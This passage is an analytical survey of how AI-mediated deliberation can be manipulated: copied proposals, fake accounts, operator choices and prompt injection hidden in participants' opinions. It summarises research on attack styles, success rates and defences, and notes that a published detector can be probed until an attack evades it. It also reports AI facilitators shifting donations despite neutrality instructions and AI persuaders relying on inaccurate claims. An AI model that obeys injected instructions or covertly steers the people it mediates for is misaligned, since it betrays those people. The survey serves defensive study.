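*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that protection against clones can be harmful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method picks it, regardless of how many neutral ones the model wrote.

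They propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. The minority in the example could easily block the insult.

However, this rule counts alternatives, so copies matter again. In the five-voter example, B's two supporters can block A if they prefer more than three fifths of the drafts to it. When A and B are the only drafts, they prefer half of the drafts to A, but adding a copy of B raises that share to two thirds, which is enough to block A. Chooi and colleagues' method is therefore safest when the drafts come from a source that participants can't flood with copies, such as a fixed model, and they note that voters must find that source broadly acceptable. The method doesn't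 stop insincere ranking either. B's four supporters among the nine representatives could veto A by falsely ranking it last.

#### Floods of similar comments

When a language model summarises comments, no voting rule limits the effect of repetition. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several models on sets of 300 opinions about ten topics. Every model's summaries represented unusual opinions less well than other opinions. The average gap was about 34 times the gap for opinions picked at random. If someone sends in 200 rewordings of one complaint, most other opinions become unusual by comparison, so the summary might represent them poorly. The study did not test this, but the risk seems real.

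A method that summarizes honest comments more accurately could make the problem of copied comments worse. *REFER* (2025) describes a prompting method in which the model first counts how often each opinion occurs, then represents the opinions in proportion. With this method, every copy of a comment would count as much as the original.

A mediator that merges duplicates as a remedy could count 200 residents who honestly signed the same letter as one person. It could instead show the letter once, with the number of people who support it, but this works only if those people exist.

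#### Training that resists copies

Copies can also distort a model's training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines the standard way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The paper shows that this method ranks answers by how often each beats the others on average, which is close to the Borda count, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of all the rest. Preference predictors learn from the same kind of data.

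Their remedy weights each answer by how distinctive it is. Software represents every answer as a point in space, and an answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. The training formula then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers.

In their illustration, the space is a square, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy share 0.42, slightly more than the third had alone. This gain shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

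Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance scored highest on the original data, but art scored highest once they added near-copies. With the weights, adding near-copies barely changed the scores. They built this case to show the problem and say it doesn't measure how often copies cause trouble in practice. Their proof assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random, so it doesn't cover voters like the five above, who always prefer the original.

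### Fake participants

Someone who can open extra accounts, which security researchers call Sybils, can change the outcome without misreporting their preferences. If B's supporters add two fake representatives who submit the supporters' true ranking of B, A, C, then B beats A by 6 to 5 and wins. Any rule that treats all accounts alike will count these two as if they were real people.

Rules that resist other kinds of manipulation can still be vulnerable to fake participants. Under the median rule, none of the five villages that wanted agreements of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years could gain by misstating its preference. But if the village that wants 8 years registers as three villages, the median rises from 5 to 6. A rule that gives nobody a reason to take part more than once is called false-name-proof, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions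 this property among the concepts that may matter when AI systems learn from many people.

Fake participants used to be easier to spot because they tended to repeat one another. A language model can now give each one a different life story and writing style, so a search for duplicates may miss them.

#### Verified membership

The simplest defence against fake participants is to admit only people on a list. A water district can invite only registered landholders and give each of them one account. But the list may leave out others who depend on the water, such as tenants, seasonal workers and the village downstream. Excluding real people can change a result just as much as adding fake ones. For example, if the two representatives who prefer C fail an identity check, B beats A by 4 to 3.

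Verification also reduces privacy. An operator that knows which landholder wrote which comment could tell a neighbour or an employer, and people who fear this may say less.

#### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to reduce this drawback. A later study, also called *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes the basic design. An issuer gives a user a credential, which the user can show to an online service to prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. Some systems scan the person's iris to establish that they are unique, and use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

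To stop fake participants, the issuer has to give each person only one credential, and the mediator has to detect when someone uses it twice. People still have to trust the issuer, perhaps with a scan of their eyes. Those who refuse, or who can't reach an enrolment point, can't take part. A credential also doesn't show that its holder lives in the valley, so the water district would still need proof of residence. It doesn't stop people from selling the use of their credentials either, or from pasting in text that someone else's AI wrote.

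#### Random selection

Organisers can also choose participants by lot, as many citizens' assemblies do to obtain a representative sample. Someone with a thousand fake accounts then can't volunteer them. This works only if the organisers draw names from a reliable list. If 30% of the accounts on an open sign-up page are fake, about 30% of a random sample will be too. Choosing by lot also leaves people out, which is hard to justify when the agreement needs their consent.

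#### Tolerating some fakes

If some fake voters can't be removed, a voting rule can still limit what they can do. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes an approach by Shahaf and colleagues that favours the status quo. Their rules aim for safety, meaning that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of genuine voters, and for liveness, meaning that genuine voters can still change it when fake voters object.

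A larger required majority provides the safety. Let $\sigma$ be the share of votes that are fake, and assume that everyone votes. If all the fakes and exactly half of the genuine voters support a change, its share of the vote is

$$\sigma + \frac{1-\sigma}{2} = \frac{1+\sigma}{2}$$

A change that needs more than this share can't pass without a majority of the genuine voters. With 90 genuine voters and 10 fakes, the change needs more than 55 of the 100 votes. If all the fakes vote against it, at least 56 genuine voters, or 62% of them, have to support it.

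The required majority grows with the number of fakes. With 60 genuine voters and 30 fakes, a change needs more than 60 votes, so it fails even if every genuine voter wants it. This is why Shahaf and colleagues can guarantee liveness only when fakes make up less than a third of voters.

The rule suits a final vote on whether to accept an agreement, because the status quo is a clear fallback. But it favours whoever benefits from the status quo. If the farmers already take most of the water, a higher threshold helps them keep it. The organisers also have to estimate the number of fakes. If their estimate is too low, the fakes may decide the vote, and if it is too high, the rule blocks changes that most people want.

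### Changing who counts and what they want

All these defences require someone to decide who belongs in the negotiation. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) treats that decision as a target for manipulation. The survey covers AI systems meant to follow society's combined values, but mediators face the same problem. Baum divides the process into standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system learns them) and aggregation (how it combines them).

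Whoever designs the process can manipulate standing by admitting only likely allies. Baum cites US voter identification rules as one of several issues that politicians do not always settle impartially. A water district could likewise defend strict identity checks as protection against fake participants while knowing that the checks mostly exclude tenants. When several rules are ethically defensible, the designers can choose the one that gives them the result they want.

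People outside the design process can also affect who has standing. Baum's examples include telling opponents the wrong voting day, refusing employees time off to vote and, at the extreme, killing people who hold rival values. A system that counts only living people would treat the survivors' values as society's values. Baum adds that if AI systems ever gain standing, someone could dominate the outcome by copying them.

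Other manipulations change what people value before the mediator collects their preferences. Suppose the farmers persuade half the town that the maintenance fund is worthless and only the water matters. Even if every resident then reports their preferences honestly and the mediator represents them perfectly, the campaign has still changed the deal. Neither a strategyproof rule nor an identity check would detect this.

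Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include education and open argument, so he doesn't think all of it is bad. People refine their values through debate, and a campaign that truthfully explained the fund's poor record would be part of that debate. He is more critical of disinformation and of forcing people to give up their values. To tell good manipulation from bad, he suggests asking whether an existing collective process permits it, whether it improves the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, or whether an independent ethical theory supports it.

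These tests can conflict, and Baum does not rank them. He argues that the standard can't come from the combined values, since anyone who had manipulated those values would also have shaped the standard. Standing is circular in the same way, because the parties can't decide by vote who is entitled to vote. One option he considers is to allow collective choice only within limits that have some other ethical basis. In the water case, such a limit could guarantee every household, including those downstream, a supply of drinking water that no coalition could bargain away. Someone would still have to set that limit, but fake accounts and copied proposals could no longer affect it.

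## Instructions hidden in participants' contributions

A participant with one account and no allies may be able to take complete control of an AI mediator through prompt injection. The participant writes an opinion that contains an instruction to the language model, and the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as an opinion.

### Why free text exposes the mediator

When a language model drafts a group statement, it receives the operator's instructions, the question, the participants' opinions and a request for the statement as one continuous text. The operator is whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions. Nothing in the text reliably separates the operator's sentences from a participant's, so the model has to judge from wording and position which sentences are instructions to follow and which are material to summarise, and it sometimes judges wrongly.

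Participants can hide instructions in their contributions because the mediator reads prose. They couldn't fit an instruction into a form that accepts only a number from 0 to 100, but the farmer couldn't have used that form to explain that the orchards need two thirds of the quota. An operator can restrict access to the model's code and training data, but it can't stop participants from writing to the mediator, because the mediator's purpose is to collect what they write.

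Prompt injection can stop a mediator from applying its rule correctly, whereas misreporting works only if the mediator applies the rule correctly to the false preferences. Under the median rule, for example, the village that wanted an 8-year water agreement gained nothing by claiming to want 18 years. But suppose a language model reads a letter from each of the five villages and reports the median. An instruction in one letter could make the model report 8 without applying the median rule, even though the rule itself is strategyproof.

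### One attacker in each group

In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025, revised early 2026), Gudiño, Contet and colleagues tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The data covered 462 questions, each with three to six written opinions. They kept the 301 questions that people could answer with yes, no or not sure, and dropped those about trade-offs, such as whether to have more schools or more hospitals. They used 62 for testing and the other 239 to train a defence.

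They gave the opinions to three small general-purpose models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, and Apertus 8B from two Swiss universities. They did not attack the Habermas Machine, which uses a simulated election to choose among drafts. Each of the three models wrote its statement directly from the opinions, without that election.

The researchers then replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and asked for a new statement. Some attacks instructed the model to abandon its task, while others were written as if the task was finished and a new one had begun. Each attack supported or opposed the policy in one of five styles: a direct order, a claim that agreement was impossible, an emotional appeal, a false expert endorsement or an invented statistic. All the attacks were in ordinary language, and the researchers did not test ones that look like computer code, which only a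 machine can read.

#### Measuring the group's position

A small classifier labelled every opinion and every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. One way to combine the opinions is the net position,

$$\text{net position} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $s_i$ is 1 if person $i$ agrees, −1 if they disagree and 0 if they are unsure. A positive result means the group agrees, a negative one means it disagrees, and zero means its position is ambiguous. If four of the nine representatives want a new reservoir, three oppose it and two are unsure, the net position is 1/9, so the group agrees. For the attack results, the researchers used a stricter majority rule, which would call this group ambiguous because fewer than half of its members agree.

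Even without an attack, most statements did not match the net position. The agreement rate was 37% for Llama, 40% for Apertus, 44% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 44% for the Habermas Machine's own statements. These rates may be misleadingly low, because a statement that fairly sets out both sides of a group split three to two could be labelled ambiguous and count as a miss. The classifier's labels are also uncertain. It matched GPT-4o's labels on 98% of the individual opinions in a test, but group statements may be harder to label because they are more likely to mention both sides.

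To separate the effect of the attacks from these misses, Gudiño and colleagues kept only cases where the statement written without an attack matched the group's majority. That left about 35,500 pairs, each with one statement written with an attack and one without. They counted an attack as successful if the two statements had different labels, even if the change was not the one the attacker wanted.

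### Which attacks worked

Attacks succeeded on every topic, with success rates on Llama ranging from about 26% to 39% across eight groups of policy questions. The style of the attack made a larger difference than the topic. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible succeeded 35% to 52% of the time, compared with 25% to 32% for emotional language and invented statistics.

The researchers compared the questions with the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties to see who would benefit from the attacks. On Llama, attacks that favoured the positions of Reform UK, the Conservatives or the Northern Irish unionist parties succeeded between 41% and nearly 80% of the time. Attacks that favoured any other party generally succeeded less than 27% of the time. The other two models showed a similar gap. The conservative and unionist advantage was especially clear on green policy. Attacks that favoured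 green, nationalist and progressive parties did relatively well on democratic rights and social control, where they succeeded around 40% of the time.

The participants' own views could explain this pattern, even without political bias in the models. An attack can change a statement only if the statement doesn't already support the attacker's side. If the participants mostly shared the progressive parties' positions, attacks in favour of those positions had less to change.

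The researchers also tested larger groups, combining 5 to 40 statements in German, French or Italian from candidates in Swiss parliamentary elections. A single attack could still change the result with more than 30 contributors, although the success rate at that size might be low.

#### Evenly split groups

A follow-up in Gudiño's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), covers seven models and shows where the attacks did the most damage. The table gives the share of statements that moved to the attacker's side.

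| Statement without an attack | Attack for the policy | Attack against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Took the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to shift in every model. When opinion is balanced, the model has no clear majority to follow, so one forceful text can change which side the statement favours. These are also the disputes in which people most need a trustworthy mediator. The models were easier to push towards supporting a policy than towards opposing it.

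### A defence in three layers

Gudiño and colleagues combined three defences. First, a detector reads each contribution separately and replaces anything that looks like an attack with a note that the opinion has been deleted. For the detector, they used GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a written policy. Their policy allows commands, emotion and strong political language, but forbids participants to address the AI or tell it what to write. The detector flagged 99.31% of 10,926 attack texts and none of 753 genuine opinions.

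Next, the system converts each remaining opinion into a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous), assigned by the classifier, and a short list of the person's reasons, written by a separate language model. The model that drafts the group statement never receives the participant's own words, so an instruction that got past the detector would reach it only if the list of reasons preserved that instruction.

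Finally, the researchers trained Llama to follow the count by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries several answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. It wrote six answers to each prompt. An answer earned points for using the required format and for matching the group's position. It also earned points for staying close in meaning to the statement that would have been written without an attack:

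$$R = 2\,\big(\cos(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{clean}}) - \cos(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{average}})\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine measures how similar two texts are. The score compares the new statement with the one written without an attack and with the average of 3,000 other statements. Subtracting the second similarity keeps the model from earning points with phrases that would fit any group. After training, the model lists each participant's position and counts them before writing the statement.

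#### What each layer contributed

In the 2026 revision, the detector and the structured opinions together reduced attack success rates to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the training reduced them to between 0% and 1.9%. These figures exclude ambiguous statements, which were the most vulnerable.

The thesis includes them, and the defence looks much weaker. For Llama, Gudiño-Rosero reports the share of statements whose position was wrong under attack:

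| Defence | Wrong position under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| The same, with a calculator tool for counting | 29.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and reinforcement learning | 20.2% |

Surprisingly, a detector that removes more than 99% of attacks lowers the failure rate by only about ten percentage points. Since the model can't follow an attack that has been removed, most of the remaining failures probably come from its poor counting or its sensitivity to any change in the prompt. The calculator improved the results without further training, which supports this explanation.

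The difference between orders and emotional appeals shows that the attacks did steer the statements, but some statements would have changed anyway, so the 57.9% is not the share of attacks that succeeded. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't leave the counting to a language model. Once every opinion has a label, a few lines of ordinary software can count the labels without error, though the model still has to write a statement that reflects the result.

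#### Why close splits remain a problem

With the full defence, more than three quarters of ambiguous statements kept their position. But after an attack against the policy, 21.1% of ambiguous statements moved to agreement, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Between 27% and 29% of statements that opposed a policy became ambiguous.

Deleting an attack can change the result in a closely divided group. Suppose two people support a policy, two oppose it and one is unsure, so the net position is zero. If one opponent submits an attack and the detector deletes it, two supporters, one opponent and one unsure person remain, and the net position becomes 0.25 in favour. Gudiño-Rosero recalculates the correct answer without the deleted person, so this change does not count as a failure. The deletion hurts only the attacker's own side, but the same would happen to someone who had unknowingly pasted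 in a template letter with a hidden instruction. A campaign could circulate such a letter among its opponents to get their opinions deleted.

### What the defence costs

#### Changes when nobody attacks

The defence also alters statements when there is no attack. The 2026 revision reports that between 1.2% and 3.7% of statements changed position, but the later thesis reports about 15%, and it is unclear why the figure is so much higher. Some of these changes may not be errors, because the undefended model also often gets the group's position wrong.

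Whether the full defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000 groups use the system and ten of them contain an attacker. On the thesis's figures, the defence would prevent about four wrong statements, but it would also change the position of about 150 statements in groups without an attacker. It would prevent more changes than it caused only if more than a quarter of the groups contained an attacker. Still, an operator might reasonably accept some random errors to stop a few deliberate ones, especially if the attackers all favour the same side.

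The detector alone seems to lose far fewer genuine opinions, since it deleted none of the 753 in the test. But that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%, which would wrongly delete the opinions of 40 people in a consultation of 10,000.

The detector would also be much harder to use on critiques. The researchers tested it only on the opinions that participants wrote at the start. In a useful critique of a draft, a participant often tells the mediator what to write. A town resident who asks it to drop a clause about pumps, or to give more space to downstream villages, would break the detector's policy. The operator would need a policy that permits requests about the draft but not attempts to silence other people, and some attacks would fall between the two.

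#### Lost nuance

The structured form leaves out much of what people write. If the farmer with the orchards opposed an even split of the water but offered to wait for money from the fund, the system would record "disagree" and perhaps a reason about orchards. If the summary left out the two-thirds threshold or the offer to wait, the mediator would lack the information it needed to find a trade. Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can weaken nuance, and that the model may invent or slant some of the reasons it writes.

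The labels also fit bargaining poorly. If the farmers say yes to a proposal and the town says no, the net position is zero, whatever the proposal is. The training rewards the model for following the majority, which is little help when an agreement needs both sides' consent. A structured form for the water negotiation would need fields for each side's weights, its minimum share and the concessions it could make. The farmers could check these before the mediator used them, which would also reveal mistakes in the conversion.

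### Larger models

All the models in these tests were small. The largest with a stated size has 20 billion parameters, while the Habermas Machine's drafting model has 70 billion, and the leading commercial models are far more capable than those tested. The thesis added newer small models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which were also vulnerable, so the problem was not limited to the original three.

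A stronger model would probably make fewer counting errors, which would remove some of the failures in the table. It might also be better at recognising an attack, but it would be better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a mediator built on a current leading model. The finding most likely to carry over is that groups with close results are the most vulnerable, since a small influence is enough to change the outcome whatever the model.

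### Systems that vote on several drafts

Because the Habermas Machine chooses among 16 drafts, an attacker has to slant more than one. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of slanting any one draft. If it affected each draft independently, the chance that all 16 were slanted would be 1 in 65,536, and the other participants' predicted rankings would otherwise favour a draft that wasn't. If it slanted either all the drafts or none, that chance would be 50%. The true risk lies somewhere between these figures, because one model writes all the drafts from the same opinions, including the attacker's. An operator could lower the risk by having the model write each draft from a different subset of the opinions.

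Participants also rank the statements and vote at the end, so they could reject an obviously slanted one. They would be less likely to notice that a statement had moved from opposing a policy to taking no clear position.

A vote protects the group less when the voters are language models too. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues let the delegates read one another's opinions and the candidate statements, so an instruction hidden in either could reach every voter. If the instruction persuaded the delegates to rank one statement first, the Schulze method would elect that statement, because it would be applying its rules correctly to corrupted rankings. A delegate that ranked the statements in a separate step, without access to other users' opinions, would be less exposed, but an instruction hidden in a candidate statement could still reach it.

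### Attackers who know the defence

The researchers measured the detector's 99.31% success rate on attacks that were not written to evade it. They wrote 40 texts in five styles and used different ones for training and testing, but an attacker could use a style outside these five. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is free to download and the researchers published the policy they gave it, so an attacker could run the same detector and rewrite an attack until it passed. Operators can keep their own policy secret, but this gives less protection if attackers can submit many contributions and see which ones the system deletes.

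Gudiño-Rosero argues that this weakness affects every published detector, because attackers can always study how it works. He would put more effort into designs that limit what an undetected attack can do.

The structured labels do this to some extent. If ordinary software counts them, a hidden instruction can change the attacker's own label but can't add a second vote or remove anyone else's. The written reasons don't have this protection because the drafting model reads them as free text, so an instruction that survived the summary could slant the wording of the statement even if the count was correct. The operator could prevent this by withholding the reasons, but then the model would have only the number of people on each side to work from.

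## Influence of the operator and the model

An operator can steer an agreement even when every party is honest, nobody has a second account and no contribution contains a hidden instruction. The operator chooses the question, the participants, the model, its prompt and the rules, and any of these choices can favour one side. The model may also favour one side without anyone intending it.

### Why consent leaves room for capture

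The parties' right to refuse protects them only from agreements that are worse for them than no agreement. In the water negotiation, suppose the operator favours the farmers and proposes that they take all the water and half the fund. The farmers get 80 points and the town gets 30. The town would have got 60 from the simple trade, but it signs because it gets 0 without an agreement.

If the farmers took 90% of the fund, the town would still get 6 points. Both deals are Pareto optimal, so a check for wasted value would not flag either one. A real town might reject 6 points out of anger, but a deal that gave it 30 could look like an ordinary compromise.

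The operator has the most influence over the outcome when a party has a poor alternative and little information. If the town could buy water elsewhere on terms worth 45 points, it would refuse the deal worth 30. If it knew of a deal worth 60 points to each side, it could hold out for that. But a town that relies on the mediator to find deals may learn only of the ones the mediator proposes.

### The operator's choices

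#### The question, the invitations and the prompt

The operator can settle part of a dispute by how it words the question. Asking how the two sides should divide the maintenance fund assumes that the farmers keep the water. Splitting the fund in half, which sounds fair, then produces the 80/30 deal.

The order of the questions matters too. Suppose the nine representatives' majorities form a cycle, as on their second ballot, and the operator replaces the Schulze method with two votes. The winner of the first vote faces the remaining draft in the second.

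| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 6 to 3 | C beats A, 5 to 4 | C |
| B beats C, 7 to 2 | A beats B, 6 to 3 | A |
| C beats A, 5 to 4 | B beats C, 7 to 2 | B |

By choosing the order, the operator can get any of the three drafts elected, although every representative votes honestly.

An operator can also shape the group without turning anyone away. An online consultation in one language will miss people who don't speak that language and people who rarely use a computer. Tessler and colleagues therefore recommend targeted recruitment, several languages and support for people with little technical experience.

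A prompt can sound neutral and still be biased. For example, an instruction to respect established uses of the river would favour farmers who have irrigated from it for decades. Prompts also affect how much people commit to in an agreement, as Habermolt's developers found when they told a model to be specific.

#### The drafts

Tessler and colleagues divide the fairness of a system like the Habermas Machine into fair generation, fair ranking and fair aggregation. Generation determines which drafts people can choose from. In the first vote among the nine representatives, draft A wins. If the model never writes A, B beats C by 7 to 2, and no one can tell from the ballots that a better-liked draft was possible.

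Ideally, the drafts together would reflect the group's opinions in proportion, while individual drafts would lean in different directions so that people could compare them. Tessler and colleagues suggest measuring this with the method they used to locate group statements between the majority's and the minority's positions. They acknowledge that the method is imperfect, because a good compromise may contain an idea that no participant had. For example, the best draft might trade water for money and resemble no participant's opinion.

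#### Unequal prediction accuracy

Fair ranking requires the preference predictor to be equally accurate for everyone. Tessler and colleagues compare a predictor that is less accurate for some people to a ballot that some voters find confusing. The predictor's errors can change the result even if they don't favour any particular draft.

Suppose the five representatives who prefer A to B write in a dialect that the predictor handles poorly. It gets their preference between the two drafts right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the four who prefer B. The average number of predicted votes is then

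$$\text{A: } 5(0.7) + 4(0.1) = 3.9 \qquad \text{B: } 5(0.3) + 4(0.9) = 5.1$$

B leads, although most of the group prefers A. If the predictor were right only 70% of the time for everyone, A would lead by 4.7 to 4.3 on average. Improving the predictor for only some participants can therefore make the outcome worse.

Tessler and colleagues discuss an adjustment that uses the model's confidence in each prediction instead of its single best guess. In this example, B would still lead by 3.2 to 2, because each prediction that is 70% certain would add 0.4 to A's side (0.7 − 0.3) and each one that is 90% certain would add 0.8 to B's. However, low confidence shows whose preferences the system has trouble predicting, so it could ask those people further questions before it ranks anything.

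#### The aggregation rule and the stopping point

The aggregation rule is the easiest of these choices to inspect. Tessler and colleagues point out that an operator could even choose a rule that deliberately gives a minority more weight, and the parties could debate that choice openly. The danger comes when the operator picks the rule after seeing the ballots. On the nine representatives' first ballot, for example, the operator could make B win by counting only first choices.

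The choice of when to stop can also favour one side. In the Habermas Machine experiments, stopping before the critiques would have favoured the majority, because the revised texts gave the minority more weight. An operator who could stop at any time might keep requesting revisions until a text they liked won. If each round had a one-in-four chance of producing such a text, five rounds would give the operator a 76% chance of getting one.

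### The charity allocation study

A facilitator can shift a group's decision even when instructed to stay neutral. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured how AI facilitators affected the division of $7,200 among nine charities. Their two studies had 879 participants, including a few dozen people who were counted twice because they took part again.

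Participants worked in groups of three. In each of three rounds, they privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the real donations, so participants had a reason to converge.

The first study, with 204 people, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each model had a short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons. Both facilitators were instructed to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

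| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Watching for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion (0–100) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in the Global Fund for Women's share | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

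Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, but there was little room to, since the typical group ended in full or nearly full agreement anyway. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. They said the summaries gave the discussion structure and the questions made them think, and many found the facilitated discussions more inclusive. But the three members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and each group sent about one fewer message.

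#### The size and cause of the shift

The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the facilitator that watched for problems, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. For a charity that would otherwise have received a third of the money, losing 5.5 points would cut its share by about a sixth. The groups' decisions determined real donations, and the fund received $838.

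Both differences were significant (p < .001) and would remain so after correcting for testing nine charities under two facilitators. However, Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The test also overstated the certainty if it treated the three members of a group as independent, because they had just influenced one another.

Parisi and colleagues suspect that repetition caused the shifts. The facilitators often restated splits that participants had mentioned, which could make an unusual proposal seem like the natural starting point. In one discussion from the first study, all three participants leaned towards two animal charities, but one had set aside 20% for orphans and another had given the orphans nothing. The facilitator asked three times whether the group would accept half for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, and everyone agreed. In another discussion, GPT-5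 mini offered three splits before anyone had proposed one, and two of the three participants chose from its list.

These transcripts show how a facilitator could influence a decision, but they don't explain why the women's charity in particular lost money. Repeating proposals could just as easily have raised its share.

#### Why satisfaction did not reveal it

Participants had no way to notice the shift. Each group discussed a given charity only once, so nobody saw what the same group would have decided without the facilitator. Researchers can detect a change of a few points only by averaging many groups. The survey also did not include the charities that lost money.

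According to the paper's abstract, participants reported greater trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators steered decisions. But the published questionnaire has no question about trust, and satisfaction was the same with and without a facilitator. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people preferred the facilitated discussions.

Ratings can miss benefits as well. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates, with each member holding some information that the others lacked. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI facilitator that didn't know the answer, 56.5% did. Participants rated their discussions about the same either way. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), another experiment on group decisions, participants also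 experienced the task and their group similarly whatever kind of facilitation they had.

The improvement suggests that facilitation helps more when people have information to share than when they already almost agree. It was equally large whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. Some participants disliked the private messages because the AI "had different responses for every group member". In a negotiation they would have good reason to worry, since an operator could privately tell the farmers one thing and the town another.

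### Separating informative from undue influence

Some influence on the parties is proper. If a mediator explains that the pumps will fail without repairs, the town may change its mind for a good reason. Anyone judging such changes needs a standard that doesn't depend on which opinion they favour.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how conversations with an AI influence people's opinions. In these polls, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. Organisers measure the participants' opinions before and after. If conversations with an AI move opinions in the same direction as the polls do, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as initial evidence that the influence is beneficial, and they treat a large difference as a reason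 to investigate.

The researchers used the results of four US polls, held between 2019 and 2023, on 65 policy proposals. They then recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion with the change in the earlier poll.

The two sets of changes were positively related, both for proposals about US politics (p = .02) and for proposals about chatbots (p = .01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship among people who had discussed travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

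#### What the comparison can miss

A mediator can have a constant slant even if its effects on opinion correlate positively with those of the polls. Suppose the polls changed opinions on three proposals by −1, 0 and 1 points, while a mediator changed them by 0, 1 and 2. The changes would be perfectly correlated, although the mediator's were all one point higher. An auditor would therefore also have to examine the size of the differences. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, and are especially concerned about those that benefit the model's developer.

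Deliberative polls are a limited standard, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the information for each poll, and old results become less useful as circumstances change. A model might also provide better information than the poll did. The researchers therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

The method suits a mediator in a public consultation better than one in a private negotiation. A water district could hold a human-led deliberation with one random sample of residents and an AI-mediated one with another, then compare how opinions changed. This would cost far more than the mediation alone. It would also be little help in judging whether 80/30 is a fair deal, because the farmers and the town can understand the facts equally well and still want different things.

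### What a deliberately biased mediator might achieve

The facilitators in the charity study had no instructions to favour anyone. A system designed to persuade might have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI shifted people's opinions on UK policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

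AI also persuaded people to donate more than professional fundraisers did. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had discussed something else, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could supply. When the researchers limited its messages to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

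Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a temporary change of mind may be enough to affect a negotiation. If a mediator convinces the town on Monday that 30 points is the best it can expect, and the town signs on Tuesday, the agreement remains in place after the persuasion wears off.

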